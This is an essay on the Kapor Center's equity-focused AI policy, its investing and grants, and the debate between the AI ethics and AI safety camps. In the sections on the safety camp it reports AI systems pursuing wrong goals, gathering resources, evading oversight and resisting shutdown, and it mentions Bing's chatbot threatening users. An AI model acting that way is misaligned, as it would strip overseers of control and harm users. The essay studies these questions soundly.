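# The Kapor Center's place in the debate between AI ethics and AI safety

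## The Kapor Center and the two camps in AI policy

The Kapor Center is a family of organisations in Oakland, California, that works on racial and economic equity in technology. Its founders and co-chairs are a married couple, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the activist and investor Freada Kapor Klein. The organisations do research, make grants, invest in start-ups, teach computer science to teenagers and campaign for technology laws. Their work on artificial intelligence concerns who builds it, whom it harms now and who profits from it.

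People who worry about AI fall roughly into two camps. The AI ethics camp focuses mainly on how AI systems already in use affect discrimination, surveillance, labour and the concentration of power. The AI safety camp focuses mainly on preventing catastrophe from highly capable AI, including loss of human control over it. Its gravest concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Kapor Center appears to belong to the ethics camp, but that depends on how the camps are defined and on what the Kapors' organisations do.

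### The founders and their organisations

Mitch Kapor founded Lotus Development Corporation and designed Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that put personal computers into offices in the 1980s. He also co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends freedom and privacy on the internet, and was the founding chair of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, according to the Kapor Center's *Mitch Kapor* page.

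Kapor Klein came from activism. In 1976 she co-founded the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, which was the first American organisation to take on sexual harassment, according to the Kapor Center's *Freada Kapor Klein, Ph.D* page. She now sits on the national board of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Lotus hired her in the 1980s to make the company the most progressive employer in America. Kapor (2025) tells that story in his MIT master's thesis, *Principles and Practices of Gap-Closing Investing*, and credits her with changing how he thought about money.

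The Kapor Center's *Who We Are* page describes how its work is divided. The Kapor Foundation does research, makes grants, puts some money into entrepreneurs and funds, and writes policy papers. Kapor Capital is a venture capital firm that invests in very young technology companies. Two younger partners, Brian Dixon and Ulili Onovakpuri, now run it, and in 2022 they raised a $126 million fund, its largest to that date. A smaller arm, Kapor Center Advocacy, argues for legislation.

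SMASH, the teaching arm, gives students about to enter the last two years of high school three weeks of computer science on one of five university campuses, with support through the following school year. Whether this changes their careers is unknown. The research organisation AIR is comparing about 500 participants with about 500 applicants who did not get a place, according to its *Evaluating the SMASH Summer Academy*, but it has not yet published results.

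### Gap-closing

The Kapors call a venture "gap-closing" if it narrows differences in access, opportunity or outcome for disadvantaged communities. Since 2011, Kapor Capital has backed only such companies, and it also seeks returns in the top quarter of venture funds. The idea was Kapor Klein's, and her husband admits he was sceptical at first because, like most investors, he assumed that doing good would cost money.

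Unlike corporate charity, gap-closing as Kapor defines it requires the benefit to come from the product itself, so that more sales mean more good. He would not count a company that sells something useless to poor people and donates part of the profit to schools. The Computer History Museum's *Investing for Equity* (2023) records a talk in which he tests a business by asking who will be better off if it succeeds, and who will not.

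One example is Pigeonly, whose founder, Frederick Hutson, noticed how much phone calls to and from prisons cost while he was in prison over a cannabis business. He started the company to undercut those prices, and it also lets families print photos from their phones and mail them to relatives inside. The gap it addresses is the price of staying in touch, and each new customer is another family paying less. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Better metrics for better culture, part 2*, the Kapors recall that Hutson had good answers to hard questions about the business. They also gave him credit for "distance traveled", meaning how far a founder has come from where he or she began, whereas most venture investors would have looked for a Stanford degree.

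The sources differ somewhat on how much identity affects investment decisions. Kapor writes in the thesis that the method is based on what a business achieves and never makes a founder's race or gender an explicit criterion. Yet Kapor Capital's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) lists the current team's diversity and hiring plans among the things the firm considers before investing. The thesis came out during a fierce backlash against diversity programmes, which Kapor mentions and which may explain the emphasis.

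The firm reported in 2019 that its portfolio was worth three times the money paid in, with an annual return of 29 percent. It excluded Uber and Twilio, two very successful early investments, because they predated its commitment to gap-closing. That was fair, but the figures are the firm's own, and part of a young portfolio's value is an estimate until somebody buys the companies.

### The leaky tech pipeline

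The investing addresses one end of a longer problem. *The Leaky Tech Pipeline* (Scott, Kapor Klein and colleagues, 2018) divides the route into the technology industry into four stages: school, higher education, the technology workforce, and entrepreneurship and venture capital. Women and Black, Latino and Native American people drop out or are blocked at each stage, for different reasons. A school may have no computer science course, a student may run out of money, a recruiter may prefer people who resemble the existing staff, and an investor may only take meetings through friends.

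Scott and colleagues think companies were right to blame universities for producing too few graduates, and critics were right to blame biased hiring or hostile workplaces, but that none of these explanations is sufficient on its own. They think this is why hundreds of millions of dollars spent on single fixes had changed so little.

Their numbers, now at least eight years old, give an idea of the leaks. Black, Latino and Native American students made up 16 percent of those taking Advanced Placement computer science, the college-level course in American high schools. Black and Latino people earned 21 percent of computer science degrees but held only 10 percent of technical jobs in the industry. Nearly 98 percent of founders with venture backing were white or Asian. The drop from 21 to 10 percent is the most revealing figure, because a shortage of graduates cannot explain it. But it probably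 overstates the loss, because the workforce includes people who graduated decades ago, when classes were whiter.

The framework covers products as well as jobs and wealth. Scott and colleagues argue that teams without diversity build worse algorithms, citing cases such as Beauty.AI, whose beauty-judging algorithm was biased against people of colour. The Kapor Center's *The Black Tech Ecosystem*, which the Foundation produced with the NAACP in 2022, discusses the exclusion of Black people from the industry alongside the harm they suffer from algorithmic bias, meaning that a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups than for others. The Kapors came to AI through this link between exclusion and biased algorithms. The claim that a lack of diversity causes worse algorithms is plausible but thinly supported here, since a list of embarrassing products does not establish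 that a different team would have caught the faults.

### Four questions that divide the camps

Four questions bring out the difference between the ethics and safety camps.

| | AI ethics camp | AI safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm comes first? | Present-day harms: injuries AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests or biased loan decisions | Catastrophe from highly capable systems, up to human extinction |
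| Who suffers it? | Particular groups, usually ones already at a disadvantage | Potentially everyone, including later generations |
| What evidence counts? | The record of systems in use: error rates by group, testimony, court files | Tests for dangerous abilities, experiments on models, and reasoning about systems nobody has built yet |
| Which remedy follows? | Audits, legal liability, a right of appeal, a say for the people affected, sometimes a refusal to build | Research on overseeing and understanding models, limits on development or a halt to it |

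Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat AI as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

A hiring model might, for example, reject qualified applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied between 80 and 100 times to employers that screen candidates with software from the company Workday, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. His lawsuit against Workday is ongoing, and the company denies his claims.

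For the ethics camp, the Workday case is a central example of what can go wrong with an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The harm is lost livelihoods among older, Black and disabled applicants, and the evidence would be rejection rates compared across groups. The remedy is to make somebody answerable, and the case has already changed the law a little. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could count as an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. A software vendor can therefore face a discrimination suit over its customers' hiring. In May 2025 the court also let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective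 action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Lawyers at the firm Duane Morris stress that a further decision in June 2026 was not a final ruling on the merits, so nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

A safety researcher can see the problem with such a model as a badly chosen objective. If a developer trains it to predict whom past recruiters picked, it will learn their prejudices as faithfully as their judgement, and the fix is a better objective and more rigorous testing before release. The ethics camp considers that fix inadequate. Roytburg and Miller describe the ethics view as one in which the fault lies in a whole social system that turns old inequities into software, and a better objective does not change the employer's power over the applicant.

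The safety camp's central case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, that escapes its operators' control and could harm everyone. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lays out the usual argument. As systems become more capable, they become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Developers specify goals imperfectly, and experiments already show systems learning the wrong ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with a wrong goal would tend to gather resources at human expense.

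The evidence is necessarily indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 national governments nominated advisers. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says that loss of control might follow if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist shutdown. It found early signs of such behaviour but not yet much skill at it, and experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. These findings date from February 2026, and models have become considerably more capable since.

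Some ethics researchers answer that the scenario assumes AI has abilities that deployed systems often lack, but this objection weakens as the systems improve. A more durable, political objection is that somebody decided to build the model and kept the profits while exposing everyone else to the risk. An ethics researcher would want to know who gave them the right. Both camps understand the other's example, but they disagree about which one should get funding and legislation. Since 2023, they have also disagreed about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

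### Where the division breaks down

The two camps are a simplification. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the labels "for the sake of convenience" and notes that alignment, the effort to fit AI to human values, sometimes counts as a third camp.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split in 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay inside one camp. They also sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51 percent of those with at least two papers came out as "mixed". The 83.1 percent figure appears to leave these mixed authors out and describe only committed members of each camp, who are about half of the field. It can be reproduced from two other figures in the paper, which reports that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' are with other ethics authors. For every collaboration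 across the divide, that makes about 2.77 inside safety and 2.14 inside ethics, or 4.91 out of 5.91, which is 83.1 percent. The mixed half may also be less mixed than the label suggests, because one safety keyword in a career otherwise spent on ethics is enough to earn it.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety research differ in subject. Topics such as racial disparity and the lack of any way to contest a decision appeared only in the ethics papers, while the safety papers alone used the vocabulary of catastrophe. Both fields raised concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Only 32 papers were openly hostile. It was more usual to ignore the other field, as three quarters of the ethics papers did. It is therefore normal for an ethics organisation never to mention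 extinction, and its silence is poor evidence that it rejects the risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including research on bias and privacy. Work on biased hiring software would then count as AI safety, though they concede that the field often uses the term more narrowly. They point out that the label matters because it affects whom politicians treat as experts.

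A third group wants neither camp's rules. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) call its members accelerationists, who expect AI to bring abundance and regard most regulation as the danger. The paper's example is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem. One text is limited evidence for describing a movement, but the group's existence shows what the other two camps have in common. Unlike Andreessen, an ethics campaigner who wants audits and a safety campaigner who wants a halt are both asking the state to restrain the industry.

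The Kapor Center does not put itself in either camp on its *Who We Are* page, so its position has to be inferred from its published priorities, its grants and the bills it backs. These are better evidence than mission statements because each involves choosing one thing over another. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Allison Scott, Ph.D* page says that Scott, first author of the pipeline paper and now chief executive of the Kapor Foundation, aims to minimise AI's harm and maximise its potential for good, which people in either camp could support. The evidence includes the Foundation's nine policy priorities and, according to the Kapor Center's *Equitable Technology Policy Initiative* page, more than $5.3 million in grants to support them.

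## 2022 to 2024: the Kapor Foundation's policy framework and the groups it funded

For years the Kapor Foundation studied the lack of diversity in technology and funded programmes to reduce it. Allison Scott conceded in Axios' *New effort aims to craft policy to diversify tech* (2022) that this work might not yet have changed the overall makeup of the workforce, and that the Foundation had never had "an explicit focus on policy". The Foundation adopted this focus on 1 November 2022, when it launched the Equitable Technology Policy Initiative.

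The initiative is based on the Kapor Center's 14-page paper *Equitable Technology Policy*. The paper is undated, but it almost certainly came out with the initiative in November 2022, because The Plug's report on the launch, *Kapor Foundation Launches Initiative to Make Trillion-Dollar Tech Industry More Equitable*, repeats its figures.

### Nine areas in three groups

The first group of proposals is about getting into technology careers, through computer science in schools and through job training. Only 53 percent of American high schools offered computer science at the time. The Foundation wanted it treated as a core subject, with more funding and a more diverse teaching workforce. For adults, it wanted more apprenticeships, hiring based on skills instead of degrees, and regulation of for-profit coding bootcamps.

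The framework's accountability proposals cover AI and three other areas. Technology companies would have to publish data on whom they employ at each level. Gig and contract workers would get minimum pay, benefits and the right to unionise, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Social media platforms would be held responsible for harassment and disinformation, partly through reform of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

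The last group, infrastructure and investment, covers universal broadband, more venture capital for founders and fund managers from excluded groups, and higher taxes on the richest technology companies and individuals. The tax proposal is bold for a foundation built on a software fortune, and the paper states outright that corporate charity and diversity pledges have not reduced inequality. The venture capital proposal includes "mandates for portfolio and firm diversity", which is in tension with Mitch Kapor's later insistence that his own investment method never makes a founder's race an explicit criterion.

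Other large funders had supported diversity in science and technology for some time, mostly through education and mentoring. *A Tech Winner Seeks Policy Change to Advance Racial Justice* (2022) describes the Kapor initiative as a little different because it pushed for legislation and focused on the technology industry itself.

### The AI page

AI gets one page of the paper, which lists five harms:

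- Health care algorithms restrict the care that Black patients receive.
- Risk scores in criminal justice classify Black defendants as more dangerous and expose them to harsher sentences.
- Hiring software, which over 55 percent of human resources professionals were using, reproduces discrimination by race, gender and disability.
- Mortgage algorithms make some applicants of colour up to 80 percent more likely to be refused.
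- Face recognition has led police to arrest innocent Black people.

The mortgage figure alone does not show that software caused the gap in refusals, since a lender's rules and staff also affect decisions.

The Foundation proposes four remedies: telling people more about the algorithms they are subject to, requiring companies to submit to audits, giving researchers data to look for unequal effects, and having federal, state and local governments provide oversight and set standards. It also wants harmful products kept off the market.

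These are sensible proposals, but an audit requires a definition of fairness, and the paper does not give one. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, describe several common definitions. Statistical parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires the lender's error rates to be the same for each group, both among people who would repay and among people who would not. If the groups differ in how many would repay, perhaps because one of them has been kept poor, a lender can meet both standards only if its decisions are unrelated to repayment. Someone therefore has to make a political choice between the two standards.

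All five harms come from software that scores, sorts or identifies people. The paper appeared a few weeks before ChatGPT and does not mention loss of control over AI.

### The argument from exclusion

The AI page makes more sense as part of the argument that runs through the whole paper, which goes roughly like this:

1. Schools, employers and investors exclude Black, Latino and Native American people from building and funding technology.
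2. The industry pays unusually well and creates enormous fortunes, so the wealth bypasses the people it excludes.
3. Teams without them, often working with biased or inadequate data, design products that work badly for them.
4. Those products then cost them jobs, loans, medical care and sometimes their liberty, which widens the original gap.

The figures for the first step date from about 2019 to 2022. Black people made up 9 percent of the technology workforce and 14 percent of the American workforce, and Latino people made up 7 and 18 percent. Black founders received about 1 percent of venture capital and Latino founders 2 percent. Only 3 percent of investors were Black. The 1 percent figure may be too high, because the paper puts investment in Black founders at $3.7 billion over 2020 and 2021 together, and all American venture investment at $330 billion in 2021 alone.

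The second step hardly needs testing, since people who don't get the jobs miss out on the salaries and shares. The third also appears in *The Leaky Tech Pipeline*, and much of the case for treating diversity as a remedy for biased AI depends on it.

### Gender Shades, then and now

The most famous evidence of unequal performance comes from *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018). They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify people in photographs as men or women. Two existing test sets were 80 and 86 percent lighter-skinned, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the final labels for skin type.

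The programs were 88 to 94 percent accurate overall, but their error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members' skin types varied widely, and found the same pattern.

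Those error rates are out of date, because all three companies released new versions within months. By August 2018 the gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and Face++'s from 33.7 to 3.6. IBM's gap was still 16.7 points, about half of what it had been.

This counts against the third step of the argument. The companies can't have changed their workforces much in that time, so engineering teams evidently can reduce a bias of this kind without becoming more diverse, once somebody has pointed it out. But somebody did have to point it out, and both authors are Black women. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for its program on the standard tests, let alone figures by skin colour. *Gender Shades* is better evidence for diversity among the people who check software than among the people who write it, though it is only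 one case.

The study also concerned guessing gender, which is a different task from recognising a face. People often confuse the two. Sears (2021), who worked on technology grants at the MacArthur Foundation, for example, describes it as a study of face recognition tools that misidentify Black people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* is a more recent survey of face recognition itself. The Federation is a Kapor partner, but the figures are mostly from government tests. Errors have fallen by about half every two years, but the ratio between groups has improved less. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a leading company puts the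 difference between racial groups in practice at a factor of only 1.5, so the size of the problem in ordinary use is rather uncertain.

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Software was only part of the problem. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. A more diverse team of programmers would not have helped him much if the police had acted the same way.

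One finding does link errors to who builds the system. Western face recognition has tended to work better on white faces, and East Asian systems on East Asian faces. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the likely cause is the training data. This is plausible, since developers use the pictures they can easily get, and those depend on where they work. The *FRTE Demographics* page from NIST, the American standards agency that tests these systems, also lists underrepresentation in training images as a possible cause of unequal false matches.

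### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the question much more directly in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They had about 400 machine learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the sort of biographical facts found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure every engineer's errors. They could also change only a candidate's gender and see whether the prediction changed.

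The experiment randomly assigned engineers to four groups. The first received biased training data, which left out some kinds of people in a realistic way. The second received data without that fault. The third and fourth received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth also received a plain guide to correcting the problem.

Most of the bias came from the data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code, and engineers who did well on a psychological test of implicit gender bias wrote code that was just as biased. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. The technical guide reduced bias for the engineers who followed it, but most did not follow it.

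The experiment did turn up one advantage of diversity. Two men were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other than a man and a woman were, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results. The arithmetic is simple. If each engineer's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging halves the variance when the two engineers' mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), but gains nothing when their mistakes are identical (ρ = 1). A mixed pair is therefore more accurate but not necessarily fairer, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake they share. If both engineers train on data that makes women look worse at maths than they are, their average will also make women look worse.

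The press overstated this. VentureBeat's article *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* contradicts its own headline by reporting that individuals of every group were about equally biased.

There are good reasons not to treat the experiment as conclusive. The "teams" never met because the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so nobody had the chance to point out to teammates that women were missing from the data. Only about 5 percent of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is far too few to say much about the groups the Kapor Foundation is concerned with. The engineers were also given a task that somebody else had chosen, whereas a lot of harm comes from choosing the wrong task.

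*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) later examined that earlier stage by having 27 pairs of software engineering students rank proposed features for a bank's AI lending system, some of them discriminatory. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member rejected the discriminatory features more consistently. The students talked to each other, which is an improvement on the earlier design. The result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance, because the sample was small and Magalhães and colleagues decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, when it happened to divide them into groups of similar size.

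The other recent evidence is testimony from practitioners. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a company operating in Brazil and Portugal, and the interviewees said that diversity helped them spot bias. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) likewise treat a lack of diversity as a warning sign. The practitioners may well be right, but neither study measured whether the finished software was fairer.

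No good evidence supports the strong version of the claim, that engineers from excluded groups write fairer code. Some evidence supports a weaker version, that mixed groups make a wider variety of mistakes and may be better at noticing a bad idea before anyone builds it. None of these experiments properly tests race. The Foundation's paper attributes biased software to poor data as well as uniform teams, so the evidence doesn't refute it, but it suggests that the audits and data access on the AI page would do more to reduce bias than the hiring proposals would. The second step of the argument still supports the hiring proposals, because access to well-paid work is worth having even if it doesn't make software fairer.

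### Following the money

The sums linked to the Kapor name in these years range from $5.3 million to $200 million, but only the $5.3 million is clearly the Foundation's own.

The Foundation had awarded that $5.3 million in the year before the launch. The Plug counts 14 recipients, an average of about $380,000 each. The money covered all nine policy areas, and some went to groups that work on disinformation or consumer protection, so only part of it was spent on AI. People from some of the Foundation's partners also reviewed or contributed to the paper, including Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a grantee, and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity. This is normal practice, but it means these groups' agreement with the paper is not independent support for its claims.

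The $200 million pledge came in November 2023, when the Kapor Foundation and nine other foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society, joined an initiative of Vice President Kamala Harris. They promised grants in five areas: protecting democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, help for workers, transparency and accountability of AI models and companies, and international rules. The announcement gives only the joint total. Kapor's part was probably well under a tenth, since an equal share would have been $20 million, nearly four times what it had given to its entire policy initiative a year earlier, and some of the other foundations are far richer.

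The third figure is $25 million, from the Kapor Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024). Kapor, Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation announced it on 29 May 2024 at a California summit on generative AI, again without saying how much each would give. The funders' list of necessary investments includes education, worker power, regulation and, unusually for an AI announcement, solving the Bay Area's housing crisis. Adding the $25 million to the $200 million could count some of the money twice, because Kapor and Omidyar took part in both commitments.

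Two smaller projects show the Foundation's own work more clearly. In 2023 it ran a training scheme in which participants turned ideas about race and technology into proposals for Congress and federal agencies (Federation of American Scientists, *Racial Equity in Tech Policy Accelerator*, 2023). In October 2024 it gave fellowships to nine academics and five journalists working on unequal access to technology careers and on AI tools (Kapor Foundation, 2024).

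### The partners

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out as co-leader of its Ethical AI team in December 2020. Google claimed that she had resigned, while Sears writes that it fired her, reportedly over her advocacy and her research criticising an AI tool meant to improve its search results. DAIR studies AI from outside the large companies. Besides Kapor, its funders include the MacArthur Foundation, which gave it $1 million in 2021, equal to almost a fifth of Kapor's whole first round of policy grants. A 2026 grant listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* pays DAIR to connect researchers who work with their own communities.

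Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased and harmful AI and is best known for its work on face analysis. Sears credits research by Buolamwini, Gebru and the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji with helping to start a movement for regulation. In June 2020, during the protests against police brutality, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Buolamwini and Gebru have since joined the argument over extinction risk.

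Color of Change is a racial justice organisation that works mainly through public campaigns. In September 2022, shortly before the Kapor launch, it proposed six policies for racial equity in technology. Several members of Congress endorsed them, including Senators Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren.

TechEquity is closer to the labour movement. According to the MacArthur Foundation, it works on the treatment of contract workers in technology and on bias in workplace tools. It also leads a California campaign that brings together unions, civil rights groups and others to shape the state's AI rules.

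The Foundation's 2023 list of partners also includes the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, Consumer Reports and the Tech Transparency Project. None of the listed groups works mainly on preventing catastrophe from highly capable AI. The closest is probably the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945 out of fear of nuclear war, but its joint project with Kapor was about racial equity.

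## Since 2023: the argument over present harms and extinction risk

In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI signed a one-sentence public statement, along with company executives and scholars from other fields. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) recall helping to draft the statement and collect the signatures. The objection they heard most often was that it distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

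In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded existing ones. In June the journal *Nature* joined them with an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

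### The distraction argument

Roytburg and Miller define the distraction argument as the claim that concern with improbable catastrophes uses up finite talent, funding and attention that could have helped people whom AI harms now, many of them in marginalised communities. On this view, equity has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative danger.

Joy Buolamwini's version of the argument is the easiest to test. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she argues that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts money and legislative attention away from the existing ones. If she is right, that shift should show up in grant budgets and parliamentary timetables.

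Timnit Gebru is more suspicious of the companies' motives. *Deep Unlearning* (Democracy Now!, 2026), an interview with her from August, is mainly about bias and inequality, including the "hegemonic views" that models pick up from the internet. She discussed extinction in another interview on 1 October, two days after President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards. According to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she thinks the extinction claims are overblown. She accuses industry leaders of marketing faulty systems as "superpowerful" while lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

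The Kapor Foundation has funded both women's organisations, but the participants in this dispute do not seem to mention the Kapor Center itself.

Companies could certainly profit from talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues write that it makes companies' products look powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and that it may lead to rules small competitors can't afford to follow. They add that it lets executives call for regulation of future machines while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance today.

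But a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as drug companies do from fear of disease. Brauner and Chan also point out that most of the signatories were academics outside industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal story as well, since ChatGPT's success could have brought in the investment first and the worry about extinction afterwards. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms. That is the most convincing part of Gebru's case, and it would hold even if the extinction risk were real.

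Gebru also objects to the safety movement's ideas, which she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace to eugenics through several overlapping movements that hope for superhuman intelligence. Silva and Oduro (2026) build on this in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that people who count only threats to humanity as a whole will never treat harm to Black people as a catastrophe. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

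Tegmark's remark shows that some safety advocates do rank the harms this way. But an idea's origins are a poor guide to whether it is true, and Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics are unsure how many AI researchers hold the beliefs in question.

### Corporate power and the distant future

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the AI industry's power, argued in 2025 that "this is a fight about power, not progress". It faulted the usual language of both camps because warnings about existential risk and about "technically framed bias" can seem remote from people's bills, jobs and health. It wanted campaigners to concentrate on these everyday concerns. One of its examples is a community group in Memphis that opposes pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre, which is near historically Black neighbourhoods where cancer and asthma risks were already high.

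Running an unbiased model would pollute Memphis as much as running a biased one. The criticism therefore applies to some of the ethics camp's own work, including the AI page in the Kapor Foundation's 2022 framework, because that page is about biased software. It applies much less to the framework's proposals on gig work and taxes.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, takes a position between the camps. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term risks but reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with human-like general cognitive abilities. They argue that this focus treats AGI's arrival as a fact to prepare for, although governments could promote or prevent it.

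Their main target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would affect, including everyone who might otherwise have been born. If 10 million billion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives on average, and hardly any present-day cause could match that.

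Müller and Spielkamp object that these probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened. They also deny that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the violation of somebody's basic rights. They suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with more complicated causes, such as the possibility that human rights abuses weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat to their survival. They admit that this suspicion needs empirical research.

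These are good objections to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations, but they are weaker against someone who thinks the risk is large and only a few years away.

### The safety camp's replies

Brauner and Chan answered the distraction argument by saying that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make systems reliably do what they intend. Their example is a health care algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients but used past spending as a stand-in for need. It discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. The Kapor Foundation's framework lists the same kind of harm.

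The other cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with software to save effort, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to push companies to give more capable systems more control.

They propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm:

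- democratic oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human control of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- less spending on making AI smarter, and more on safety, transparency and social effects

Most ethics campaigners could endorse this list, and the Kapor Foundation had already asked for audits. But an auditor who looks for racial gaps in loan refusals needs different skills from one who tests whether a model can evade control, and someone still has to decide how many of each to hire. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

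Other defenders accept that the causes compete and argue that extinction should take priority because nobody can put it right afterward, whereas a court can compensate a rejected job applicant. The title *Big bang, low bar*, from a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, sums up the principle that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention.

This argument works even if we count only people alive today. A research programme that lowers the probability of extinction by δ saves δN lives on average, where N is the number of people alive. If N is 8 billion and δ is only a thousandth of a percentage point, that is 80,000 lives.

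The weak point is δ, because nobody can observe how much a particular grant reduces the risk of extinction. It might not reduce the risk at all, and the research might even speed up dangerous work. The results of *Gender Shades*, by contrast, were visible within months as companies corrected their software. Present harms can also be irreversible for the people who suffer them. Christopher Gatlin, for example, spent 17 months in jail after a face recognition search. Still, an uncertain δ justifies spending less on preventing extinction than the arithmetic suggests, and it would be odd to conclude that the right amount is zero.

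### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for a total of about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. He told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and welcomed his account of what people inside the labs were thinking. But Marcus thought the extinction scenario was absurd and that the constant attention to it had made AI's real risks worse.

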